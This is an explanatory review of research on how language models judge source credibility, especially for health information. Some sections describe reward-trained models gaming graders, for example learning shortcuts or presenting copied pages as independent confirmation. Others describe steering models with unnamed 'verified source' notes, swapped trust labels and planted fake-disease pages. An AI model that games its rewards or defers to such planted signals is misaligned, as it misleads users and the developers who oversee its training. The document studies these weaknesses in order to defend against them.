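Preferring governments to strangers is fairly crude. A health system also needs to tell reliable publishers from unreliable ones of the same type, and models seem much worse at that. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this with 132 real news outlets that other researchers had scored for reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told the model that one of the outlets had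 given a particular figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or a half, a third, twice or three times the true value.

The models changed their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones only about as often as expected by chance. An outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at changing their answers when the new figure was closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

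A difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the strong preferences that Khan and colleagues found among news outlets. Khan and colleagues asked for the story with the higher journalistic standards, which invites a judgement of the outlet, while Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for a number. A model may have learned an outlet's reputation and still make little use of it when answering a factual question. Telling models to rate the source's reliability before answering was one of several instructions that improved results, which is consistent with this explanation.

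The influence of popularity is a concern for health information. A large commercial health portal may be much better known than a small charity for people with a rare disease, but that doesn't make its page on the disease more accurate.

### Asking models which sources they trust

Three of these studies found that models often can't report their own preferences accurately. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was, and the ratings had little to do with which passages the models sided with when answering. Khan and colleagues compared the rankings models gave when asked directly with the rankings implied by their choices. Agreement between the two varied widely across models and kinds of source, and preferences usually appeared stronger in the direct answers than in the choices.

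Schuster and colleagues made the same comparison for 15 contrasts between kinds of source in 13 models, 195 cases in all. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, the model stated a significant preference for one kind of source but significantly favoured the other when it had to resolve a conflict. Asking a model about its preferences is therefore a weak substitute for testing its choices.

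### When the source outweighs the quality

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run their own searches. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. For each request, a model searched the web, received up to ten results and selected one or more. None of the requests concerned health information, though those for research papers come closest.

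Sources differ in what they offer, so simply counting how often a model selects each one would be misleading. The researchers had another language model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, with the source names hidden. They compared items from different sources only if both met exactly the same requirements, and they rotated the list so that every item appeared once in every position.

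From these comparisons they calculated a rating β for each source, much as chess players get ratings from their games. An average source has a rating of 0. The rating gives a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The number ν reflects how often the comparison ends in a tie because the model selected both items or neither. If ν = 2, for example, a source with a rating of 0.5 has a τ of about 0.12, so the model would select its items about 12 percentage points more often than an average source's.

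Every model favoured some sources and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed with one another. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. These preferences concern particular companies, so a ranking of source types would miss them.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other. The table shows how often the model chose the worse item, counting only cases where it chose exactly one of the two. The figures are medians across models and areas.

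| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

These figures alone don't prove that the names caused the choices. A favoured site might have better descriptions, which the list of requirements would not capture. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the searches with the names and web addresses hidden. The preferences weakened, and most of the difference returned when the addresses were shown again.

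They also swapped the sources of matched items without changing the titles or descriptions. The same item did better under a favoured source's name in every model and area. The advantage ranged from 19 to 65 points for shopping, 9 to 21 for research papers and 3 to 24 for accommodation. If health searches work similarly, a sparse page from a famous hospital could beat a more complete one from a little-known charity, but these experiments did not test that.

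### False advice in clinical notes

The largest health study, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), tested whether language models would accept false medical claims in three kinds of text. Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, describes these as real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One of the altered notes advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

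Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with a neutral prompt, the 20 models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives nearly the same figures and an overall acceptance rate of about 32%.

The false claims in the discharge notes differed from those in the Reddit posts, so the source alone may not explain why models accepted them about five times as often in the notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* explains that physicians picked 140 widespread rumours from more than 760 forum posts. Models' training data probably included many articles debunking such rumours. The false advice in each discharge note was new and appeared among presumably sound recommendations. The physicians' invented scenarios also had a low acceptance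 rate, which suggests that clinical language alone isn't enough to make models accept a claim.

A cleaner test kept the claim the same and changed only how the prompt introduced it. When the prompt said that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim, the models accepted it more often overall, but this made little difference for the Reddit myths. When the prompt said that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 points on average. The models were also checking the prompts for faulty reasoning, so an obvious appeal to popularity may have made them more likely to reject the claim. Silent repetition, as in the experiment with duplicated tables, contains no explicit appeal for the models to detect.

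GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%, according to Dennstädt. Larger models generally did better. Medically tuned models did consistently worse than general ones, according to a *Lancet* comment reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current systems may well accept fewer false claims.

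### When a source sounds rigorous

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that a page can gain influence by describing its methods, even if its statistics are impossible. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, which in one scenario was the prevalence of a disease. The researchers then changed how one source presented its estimate and measured how far the model's answer moved towards it:

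influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (this source's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the others average 10%, this source gives 20% and the model answers 16%, the source's influence is 0.6.

When the source disagreed with all the others, a bare claim had almost no influence. A plausible description of methods moved the answer most of the way towards the source's estimate, and valid statistics moved it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of the additional shift that valid ones did. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so difficult words alone do not explain these shifts.

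The models could often recognise the problem when they were looking for it. In the public health scenario, the impossible statistic was an implausibly high correlation. When the researchers showed the claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, five of the six models identified the flaw 75% to 97% of the time. In the group chat, the same five models' written reasoning questioned the statistic at most about 6% of the time. (The remaining model, GPT-5.4, found the flaw in only 20% of reviews, and its reasoning was not available.)

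This resembles the main weakness of the JAMA benchmarks, which credit a page for having references whether or not they support its claims. It also differs from Wan and colleagues' finding two years earlier that references and technical language did not make pages more convincing. The models are newer, and the task involves a colleague's numerical estimate rather than a web page on a controversial subject, so it isn't clear which change matters more.

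Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. They conclude that this produced general distrust, because the models that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are more encouraging, since the instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05.

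### Where the preferences come from

Nobody has traced a particular preference, such as the one for NEJM on health papers, to its cause. But there is evidence about three stages at which preferences could arise or grow: the initial training on large amounts of text, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and when the model answers a question.

**Initial training.** Khan and colleagues found that models from different developers ranked sources similarly whenever their preferences were strong. This suggests a common cause, and the obvious candidate is the web text that all developers use. People often write about which newspapers and journals they trust, and a model trained on that text would learn these reputations. Larger models also had stronger preferences, perhaps because they can retain more of this information.

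The researchers tested a simple version of this explanation by counting how often outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News, for example, appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The training text could still be the cause, because the counts combined praise with criticism, such as complaints that an outlet has no journalistic standards.

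Later training can give two models different source preferences even when they share the same initial training. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a version of the same base model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

Song and colleagues showed how this could happen with an experiment on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of responses to make the one labelled better more likely. They used 5,000 pairs in which the better response always chose the product that met more of the user's requirements. They labelled the products with made-up shops such as Kelto and Varnis, and varied how often the better product came from one of them. They then tested the trained models on pairs of equally good products. They also repeated the experiment with Amazon and three real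 competitors.

| Better product came from the target shop in | Choice of a made-up target shop | Choice of Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| No training | about 50% | 54–63% |
| 50% of pairs | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% of pairs | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% of pairs | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The models learned the shop's name as a shortcut, even though the labels never rewarded the shop itself, because the name predicted the right choice most of the time and was presumably easier to use than a comparison of the products. The second row shows that balanced training can also remove a model's existing preference.

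The same thing could happen in health without anyone intending it. Suppose a company pays doctors to compare pairs of answers, and the better answer in most pairs cites a national health agency. The model might learn that citing an agency is what makes an answer good. This would usually work, but it would fail when the agency's page is out of date or doesn't support the claim. The developer could reduce the problem by including more pairs in which a weak answer cites an agency and a good one cites a lesser-known source. Exact balance would go too far, since a health agency's name really is evidence that a page is accurate. (Training a model on explicit credibility labels is a different method, which aims to create a preference on purpose.)

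Models also seem to rely on their preferences when information is missing. When a user specified a price but the search results didn't mention one, models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by reasoning that it usually had low prices. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, the favoured shop's share fell in all five models they tested, by between 3 and 28 points. Models might similarly rely on a publisher's reputation when a health page doesn't mention side effects or the strength of its evidence.

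### Can instructions remove a preference?

Telling a model to ignore its preferences has mostly failed. In the news experiment, an instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, and the models' choices hardly changed.

Instructions worked better when they gave the models another basis for choosing. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when Khan and colleagues told it to prioritise price, up from 48%. When Song and colleagues told models that the less favoured shop was usually cheap, the favoured shop's share fell by 7 to 23 percentage points. But that instruction replaced one assumption about a shop with another that might also have been false.

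Telling a health assistant what to look for in a source, such as pooled trials or a recent review date, may therefore be more useful than telling it to be impartial.

### When deference to institutions is reasonable

Some preference for institutions is what a careful reader would have too. Suppose a health agency is right about 90% of the treatment claims it publishes and a supplement seller about 40%. They make independent errors, and they now contradict each other on a question where one of them must be right. The probability that it is the agency is

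0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 93%

A model that had no other information and gave both pages equal weight would be throwing away useful evidence.

The source should no longer decide the answer once the pages contain better evidence. In this example, the odds in the agency's favour are 13.5 to 1. Suppose the seller's page links to a large trial published after the agency's last review, and such a trial would be 20 times as likely to exist if the seller were right. The odds fall to 13.5 / 20, or about 0.7 to 1, so the agency has about a 40% chance of being right. A model that still followed the agency would make the same kind of mistake as the search models that chose a worse product because of where it came from.

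Deference also makes sense only if the institution knows about the subject, so NEJM's low score for computer vision papers is reassuring. A national health agency deserves a lot of weight on whether ginkgo helps tinnitus, but much less on whether a particular shop's capsules contain the dose on the label, unless the agency has tested them.

A claim of authority is also much weaker evidence than an identifiable authority. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. The note identified neither the source nor who had verified it, so it gave the models almost no reason to change their answers.

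Models also differ in how they respond to a source's stated accuracy rate. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and told the models how often that source was right. By the study's measure, Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated rate was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5.4's behaviour hardly changed. Gemma's response may be reasonable, because an unsure model should defer to a source that is right 90% of the time. Whether Gemma deferred too much depends on how confident it was beforehand and whether the stated rate was true.

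*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models hints on multiple-choice questions and told them how often the source of the hints was right. The models moved towards the hinted answer even when the stated rate was 0%. They should have moved away from it, because a source that is always wrong rules out one of the options.

Models seem to be guided better by actual results than by a bare percentage. Guan showed six models a log of 20 weekly forecasts of a river's level by two villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other ten. All six gave more credence to new forecasts from the more accurate villager, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. A health system could provide a similar record for publishers, such as how often their treatment pages had agreed with later Cochrane reviews, though someone would have to compile it.

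Deferring too strongly to institutions also has risks. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that industries can capture or lobby them, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than official sources. Patients on a forum may likewise describe a side effect before any agency lists it. Their posts are poor evidence of how common the effect is, but if another patient asked about it, a model that always followed the agency would answer that the effect doesn't exist.

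## Can a model be trained to weigh credibility?

Developers can also train a model to weigh credibility, either by giving it examples that use credibility labels well or by rewarding it when it handles sources well. Researchers have tried both, but most of their training signals measure something other than credibility.

### Learning from labelled documents

Pan and colleagues found that ordinary models made poor use of credibility labels in a prompt, so they trained models to use them, a method they call credibility-aware generation. They built about 15,000 training examples from existing question-answering, reading and dialogue datasets:

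1. A retriever scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and software sorted the scores into high, medium and low "credibility".
2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of how the documents and their labels led to that answer.
3. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to write the same explanation from the question and labelled documents alone.

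GPT-3.5 never had to decide which document to believe, because it already had the answer. The fine-tuning minimised the standard loss for language models:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | question, labelled documents, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the next word or word piece in the explanation. The loss falls as the model gives those words a higher probability. The loss has no separate term for credibility, so the model learns to use the labels only as far as they help it predict the explanation.

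The researchers chose three levels because finer scores seemed to make models less accurate. When they gave four untrained models scores from 0 to 9 instead, accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons.

For their benchmark, they defined credibility more broadly:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is relevance and S is the source's reliability, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the document's age, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the health service's page on ginkgo has medium relevance (2) and high reliability (3), and is eight months old, with a threshold of six months. Its age lowers its relevance by one level, so its credibility is min(2 − 1, 3) = 1, or low. A new page from the supplement seller, with high relevance and low reliability, also has a credibility of min(3, 1) = 1. The two pages get the same label for different reasons, and the model can't distinguish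 between them.

The benchmark's longest age threshold was six months. That suits the news questions it was designed for, but the same rule would also rate a four-year-old Cochrane review as low-credibility.

### The fake news test

One part of the benchmark used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Each question came with a genuine article and fake ones that GPT-3.5 or Qwen had written to support a wrong option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when three quarters of the articles were fake. Guessing would score 25%.

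| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43 or 19 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained for credibility | not tested | 44 |
| Mistral 7B, trained for credibility | not tested | 61 |

Llama 2 70B has two figures for accuracy without labels because the paper's main results and appendix disagree. The main results give 43.0%, which would mean that labels lowered its accuracy to 27.9%. The appendix gives 19.2% for the same test, which would mean that labels raised its accuracy. The appendix figure is more plausible, because the model scored only 27.7% when half the articles were fake, and adding more fake articles should not have improved its score.

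The trained Mistral model did much better than any untrained one, but the labels may not account for all of the gain from training. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same questions without labels. With labels in the prompt, this model scored 38% in the main results and about 42% in the appendix, close to the 44% scored by the version trained on labels. Training on labels made a much larger difference on questions about recent events, where low labels marked outdated or irrelevant documents. The version trained on labels scored 83% on these questions, compared with 59% for the version trained without them.

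A better prompt also helped. Without extra training, ChatGPT reached 45% on the fake news test when the prompt told it to analyse the content and credibility of each document.

The test is also easier than judging real sources. The researchers labelled every fake article as low reliability because they knew it was fake, so the labels revealed much of the answer. The training labels came from relevance scores, so the models never practised judging a publisher. They learned to favour documents with a high label, whatever the label was based on.

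The quality of the labels therefore matters a lot. Pan and colleagues replaced the retriever's labels with ideal ones, marking passages that contained the evidence as high credibility and all others as low. The trained Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose by an average of 14 percentage points on three datasets. A model that follows labels this closely would presumably also follow a mistaken high label on the seller's page.

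### How far should a label influence the answer?

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a model should judge whether a claim is true from the text of the evidence alone, and use a source's label only to adjust its confidence and decide whether to search again. One of the paper's reasons is that labels can be wrong or out of date, and if they influenced the verdict, an attacker who could change the labels could change the verdict too.

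Models were tested on 1,584 claims with labelled evidence. When the high and low trust labels were swapped, without changing any text or source name, the models' confidence and search requests almost always moved in the intended direction. But in the main test, the swap also changed 7.6% of confident verdicts for Qwen3 4B and 10.5% for Qwen3 8B.

Many of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which can be a reasonable response to less trusted sources. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to justify. For a 4B model that the researchers had trained further, 74% of reversals were on claims where the swap only lowered labels. If every trusted source is labeled less trustworthy and the text stays the same, the model should be less sure, but it has no new reason to believe the opposite.

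However, the proposed rule goes too far when sources contradict each other, because a publisher's record is then useful evidence, as in the earlier example of the agency and the seller. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible. A more practical rule might let labels decide between conflicting sources that are otherwise equal, but not reverse a verdict when all the labels are lowered together.

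Stating the researchers' rule in the prompt made the problem worse. For the further-trained 4B model, the share of confident verdicts that changed rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all of these changes involved "not enough information", probably because the prompt also included advice to search again when the model had only low-trust evidence.

### What an answer-only reward misses

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe how this works for search agents, models that control their own searches. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the rewards:

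advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the ginkgo question and gets two right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts each get an advantage of +1. Training reinforces both equally, even if the model read the health service's page in one and guessed in the other, citing the seller.

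In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions made up of many linked clues. Agents trained only on final answers tended to settle on an answer that fitted the last few clues and skip the rest. On one set of questions, training a 30-billion-parameter model this way reduced the average number of pages it cited from 3.8 to 3.5, and the number of clues it backed with connected evidence from 4.5 to 4.0 out of about ten.

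The reward is also the same for useful and useless steps within an attempt. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *STAMP* that 83.5% of the steps in successful attempts uncovered none of the evidence needed to answer the question, yet GRPO reinforced them as much as the rest. In failed attempts, 7% of steps uncovered useful evidence, but GRPO still discouraged them.

Correct answers from a working product can have the same weaknesses. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 85, the cited sources were not independent, for example because several pages repeated one original report. Another 32 overlooked a conflict between sources.

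### Rewarding citations and evidence

Zhang and colleagues added a reward for evidence. A language model first splits each training question into single facts with blanks for the names that the agent has to find. A fact counts only if the final response fills in its blanks, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The total reward is

R = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts established / highest share in the group)

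where "correct" is 1 or 0. A correct attempt that established four of eight facts, in a group where the best established all eight, would get 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer gets nothing, however good its citations.

The conditions stop agents from earning the reward in useless ways. Without the requirement that facts connect to the answer, a 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web search questions, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. The agents had learned to find names that matched single facts but were unrelated to the answer. When wrong answers could also earn the evidence reward, accuracy fell to 13.3%. The researchers also counted at most 20 cited pages, so an agent could not increase its reward by citing more.

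With the full reward, the 30-billion-parameter agent answered 24.8% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.9% with answer-only training. But the method needs questions that can be broken neatly into separate facts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer directly to training on open-ended questions, such as which tinnitus treatments are worth trying.

Xu and colleagues' method rewards the search steps that found the evidence. When a cited page supports a required fact, their software finds the step at which that page first appeared and gives the step a credit c. It then adjusts the advantage:

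new advantage = A × (1 + sign(A) × c)

With a credit of 0.2, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.2 and one of −1 becomes −0.8. The agent is therefore rewarded more for a good search in a successful attempt and penalized less for a good search in a failed one. Adding this credit raised accuracy by 2.0 to 5.5 points on three sets of search questions.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses agents that fill gaps in the search results from memory. Each time the agent searches, the system also gives the model the same query separately, without its earlier reasoning, and records the information it recalls. The agent sees the search results and the recalled information side by side and has to declare which one its answer comes from. It earns rewards for a correct answer, the right format, and an answer that matches the declared origin.

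The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how often an agent's reasoning had no basis in the information it had been given. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate was 16.1% with Search-R1, an earlier method, and 4.1% with SOAR. Among correct answers, the rate fell from 7.6% to 1.3%. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 37.2% to 41.4%.

A match doesn't prove that the agent relied on what it declared, because either declaration passes if the search results and the model's memory both contain the answer. SOAR also doesn't distinguish good pages from bad ones. The "source" in its name means search results or memory, not a publisher. Most of the training and testing used Wikipedia, and Huang and colleagues leave deliberate misinformation to future work.

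### Support is not credibility

The ginkgo example shows what these rewards leave out. Suppose the reference answer is that trials have shown no clear benefit and the evidence is very uncertain.

| Answer | Cited page | Correct | Supported | Credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear benefit | Health service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No clear benefit | Forum thread | Yes | Yes | No |
| No clear benefit | Supplement seller | Yes | No | No |
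| Ginkgo relieves tinnitus | Supplement seller | No | Yes | No |

An answer-only reward gives the first three rows the same score. A reward for correctness and support rules out the third, but it still scores the health service the same as the forum, where one poster passed on what a doctor had said about the trials. None of the three methods above scores the credibility of the cited page. The forum answer is correct in this case, but the model will have no answer key once people are using it, and a model trained to accept forum posts will eventually repeat one that is wrong.

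Rewarding correct answers can still teach a model about credibility indirectly. If reliable publishers are usually right on the training questions, a model that trusts them earns more reward. But the model may learn a crude shortcut, much like the models that learned to favour a made-up shop's name.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO to check claims, rewarding the format, the correct verdict and the citation of evidence, but not responses to trust labels. In the training data, every claim that had a low-trust source was false. After training, the share of the 8B model's confident verdicts that changed when the trust labels were swapped rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. The increase came entirely from changes to or from "not enough information", while outright reversals became less common. The 4B model changed little. The researchers did not test whether the link between low trust and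 false claims in the training data caused the 8B model's increase.

They also added reward terms to make the 4B model's confidence and search requests follow source trust, but this did not make its verdicts less dependent on the labels. Training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, but with the same correct verdict, slightly reduced label-driven changes, from 8.9% to 7.8% of confident verdicts, while confidence still responded to the labels. It did not reduce reversals, and it had no detectable effect on the 8B model.

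### A reward that considers authority

Zhao and colleagues' reward comes closest to scoring credibility. It puts each answer through a series of checks:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have independent origins?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict between sources?
5. If the sources agree, does the answer avoid overstating or understating what they establish? If they conflict, does it explain which source holds which position?
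6. If they conflict, does it properly weigh their authority, dates and internal consistency?

The answer's grade is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes all that apply. Its reward is (grade − 1) / 6. An answer citing three shops that copied one manufacturer's claim about ginkgo would fail the third check and earn 0.33. The reward therefore addresses false agreement, which misled RA-RAG's voting method.

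The reward is much weaker when unreliable sources agree independently. An answer that relied on two sellers citing different poor studies could earn the full reward if the search returned nothing to contradict them, because the authority check applies only to conflicts. Each document also comes with an authority level already assigned, and the reward depends only on how the answer uses that level.

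The researchers trained a small model to apply these checks, then used its grades to train Qwen3 8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not supply the training reward, graded 512 answers before and after training. The average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19, but much of this improvement came from basic citation. Answers failing the first check fell from 186 to 20, while those failing because their sources were not independent rose from 123 to 172. Only 50 answers passed every check, up from 25, and some of those 50 may have had no conflict to resolve, so at most one answer in ten passed the authority check.

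The experiment also gave the model a fixed set of documents and trained only how it wrote the answer, so it could not learn to search for better sources. Because the reward had no term for correctness, better grades don't show that the answers were more accurate.

### What human raters reward

People can also provide the reward. Typically, raters compare two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training favours answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI introduced WebGPT, an early search system of this kind, based on GPT-3. Its raters considered how trustworthy the sources were and how well they supported the claims, then chose the better answer overall.

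The reward model learned from raters' overall choice, so an untrustworthy source lowered an answer's score only if it affected that choice. Raters also had to weigh sources against clarity and usefulness, and a single preference doesn't show which factor decided it. Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable model might select sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence.

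Ordinary users may be even easier to impress. Search Arena, a dataset that Mihran Miroyan and colleagues released in 2025, contains about 12,000 votes by people who compared answers from two search-enabled models. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. They also generally favoured answers that cited community platforms.

Users who vote on a chat answer rarely have time to open every link, so a long list of citations may look to them like careful research. A model trained on such votes could learn to add links regardless of the source's credibility, including links to the ginkgo seller's page. Zhang and colleagues' limit of 20 pages would prevent the longest lists but wouldn't improve the remaining citations.

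### What a sound training signal would need

A better training signal would start with questions whose answers come from pooled evidence, including some where the right answer is that the evidence is uncertain. The documents for each question should include real disagreements, because a model can learn little about credibility from pages that all agree.

The credibility labels should come from something other than relevance, such as clinicians' vetting or a publisher's record of agreement with later reviews. Relevance, age and reliability should also remain separate. The labels could then show that the health service's page is slightly old and the seller's page is unreliable, whereas Pan and colleagues' rule would label both "low".

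The training examples should also include cases where the credible source is wrong, at roughly the rate this happens in practice. In the earlier calculation, an agency was right in about 93 of every 100 disagreements with a seller, so the seller should be right in about seven of every 100 such disagreements in the training set. The documents in those cases need to show why the seller is right, because otherwise the model can't learn when to make an exception.

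The reward should count pages that copy each other as one source, and it should depend on credibility even when all the sources agree. Searches that find good sources should also be rewarded. Xu and colleagues' method could do this with a small change, by giving credit only when the supporting page is also credible. A search for "ginkgo tinnitus Cochrane" would then get more reward than one that found the same claim on a forum.

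Finally, developers need to test whether the model has learned to weigh credibility or only to get high grades. They could swap the labels and publishers' names, make kinds of changes that were not used in training, and have a different model or a clinician grade the answers. Zhao and colleagues also suggest testing questions for which every supporting page comes from one original source. No honest answer to such a question can get past the third check, so a higher grade means that either the grader made a mistake or the model has learned to present copies as independent confirmation.

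## How are credibility signals gamed?

Once publishers learn that a search system or a training reward favours pages with references, they have a reason to add references, even if their pages are wrong. References then become weaker evidence of credibility.

The value of a credibility signal as evidence depends on how much more common it is on accurate pages than on inaccurate ones. Suppose 80% of accurate pages about herbal supplements list references, and 20% of inaccurate ones do. Finding a list then multiplies the odds that a page is accurate by 80 / 20 = 4. If a search engine starts to rank pages with references higher, and half of the inaccurate pages without a list add one, the share among inaccurate pages rises to 60% and the multiplier falls to about 1.3. If all the inaccurate pages add a list and the share among accurate pages stays at 80%, the multiplier falls to 0.8, and a list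 is slight evidence that the page is inaccurate.

Faking a signal pays if

G > c + p × L

where G is the gain from being ranked or cited more often, c is the cost of the fake, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is the loss that follows. If six references bring the ginkgo seller an extra $500 a month and take an hour to find, the seller will add them unless it expects a penalty.

A credibility signal stays informative if it costs honest publishers less than they gain by displaying it, and costs dishonest publishers more than they gain. Economists call this a costly signal, but a high price alone is not enough. A $10,000 accreditation fee with no inspection would exclude small charities for patients and admit any supplement company that could pay.

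### What each signal costs to fake

The table lists five common signals, roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is based on judgement, not measurement.

| Signal | What a fake takes | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Changing one line of text | An older copy of the page with the same content |
| Reference list | Invented papers, or real ones that don't support the claim | Looking up each paper and reading it |
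| Reviewer's name | An invented expert, or a real one who never saw the page | A professional register, or asking the expert |
| Domain's reputation | Years of good work, or space on a respected site that checks little | Judging the page separately from the site |
| Agreement among independent sources | Many pages that only look separate | Tracing each claim to its origin |

Fake references can get past experts. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, that flagged thousands of references to works that apparently don't exist. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were suspect. Many of the flagged references may be language model errors rather than deliberate deception, but the papers containing them were still published. Software could catch a lot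 of these references because the invented titles often came with identifiers that belong to unrelated papers, but it would not catch the ginkgo seller, whose 2011 review is real.

An expert's name or face has also become easy to fake. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) mentions reports of AI-generated "doctors" giving dubious advice to millions of social media users. A register of licensed doctors would expose an invented one, but if a page uses a real doctor's name without permission, the register will only confirm that the doctor exists. Imitations of real people can be hard to spot, and listeners recognise AI voice clones only about 60% of the time, according to Malkoç's *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026).

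Building a domain's reputation takes time, but a new publisher can place its content on a domain that is already trusted. Universities host student pages, news sites carry sponsored articles, and archives accept papers after light screening. If a model assigned a single credibility prior to each domain, it would give all of these the same weight as the site's best work.

Agreement between sources used to be the hardest signal to fake, because several organisations had to publish the same conclusion. Malkoç argues that AI has changed this because one person can now produce copycat websites, patient testimonials and social media profiles around a false claim within hours. He calls this the synthetic chorus effect. His proposed framework still needs testing, but models in the experiment with duplicated tables changed sides when they saw one account's table twice, so many reworded pages might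 well sway them too.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an illness called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, caused by too much blue light from screens. The team described it in two posts on Medium, an open blogging site, and in two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

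Osmanovic Thunström explained how she designed her fake disease in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She invented a university because universities rank highly as sources, and a researcher because people value individuals more than companies. She put the name on several sites to make it seem credible to an AI system. The fake combined an expert's name, an institution's reputation and apparent agreement between sites, and she made no great effort to spread it.

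The team also made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements and wrote in at least one paper, "This entire paper is made up." The disease's name was also a clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

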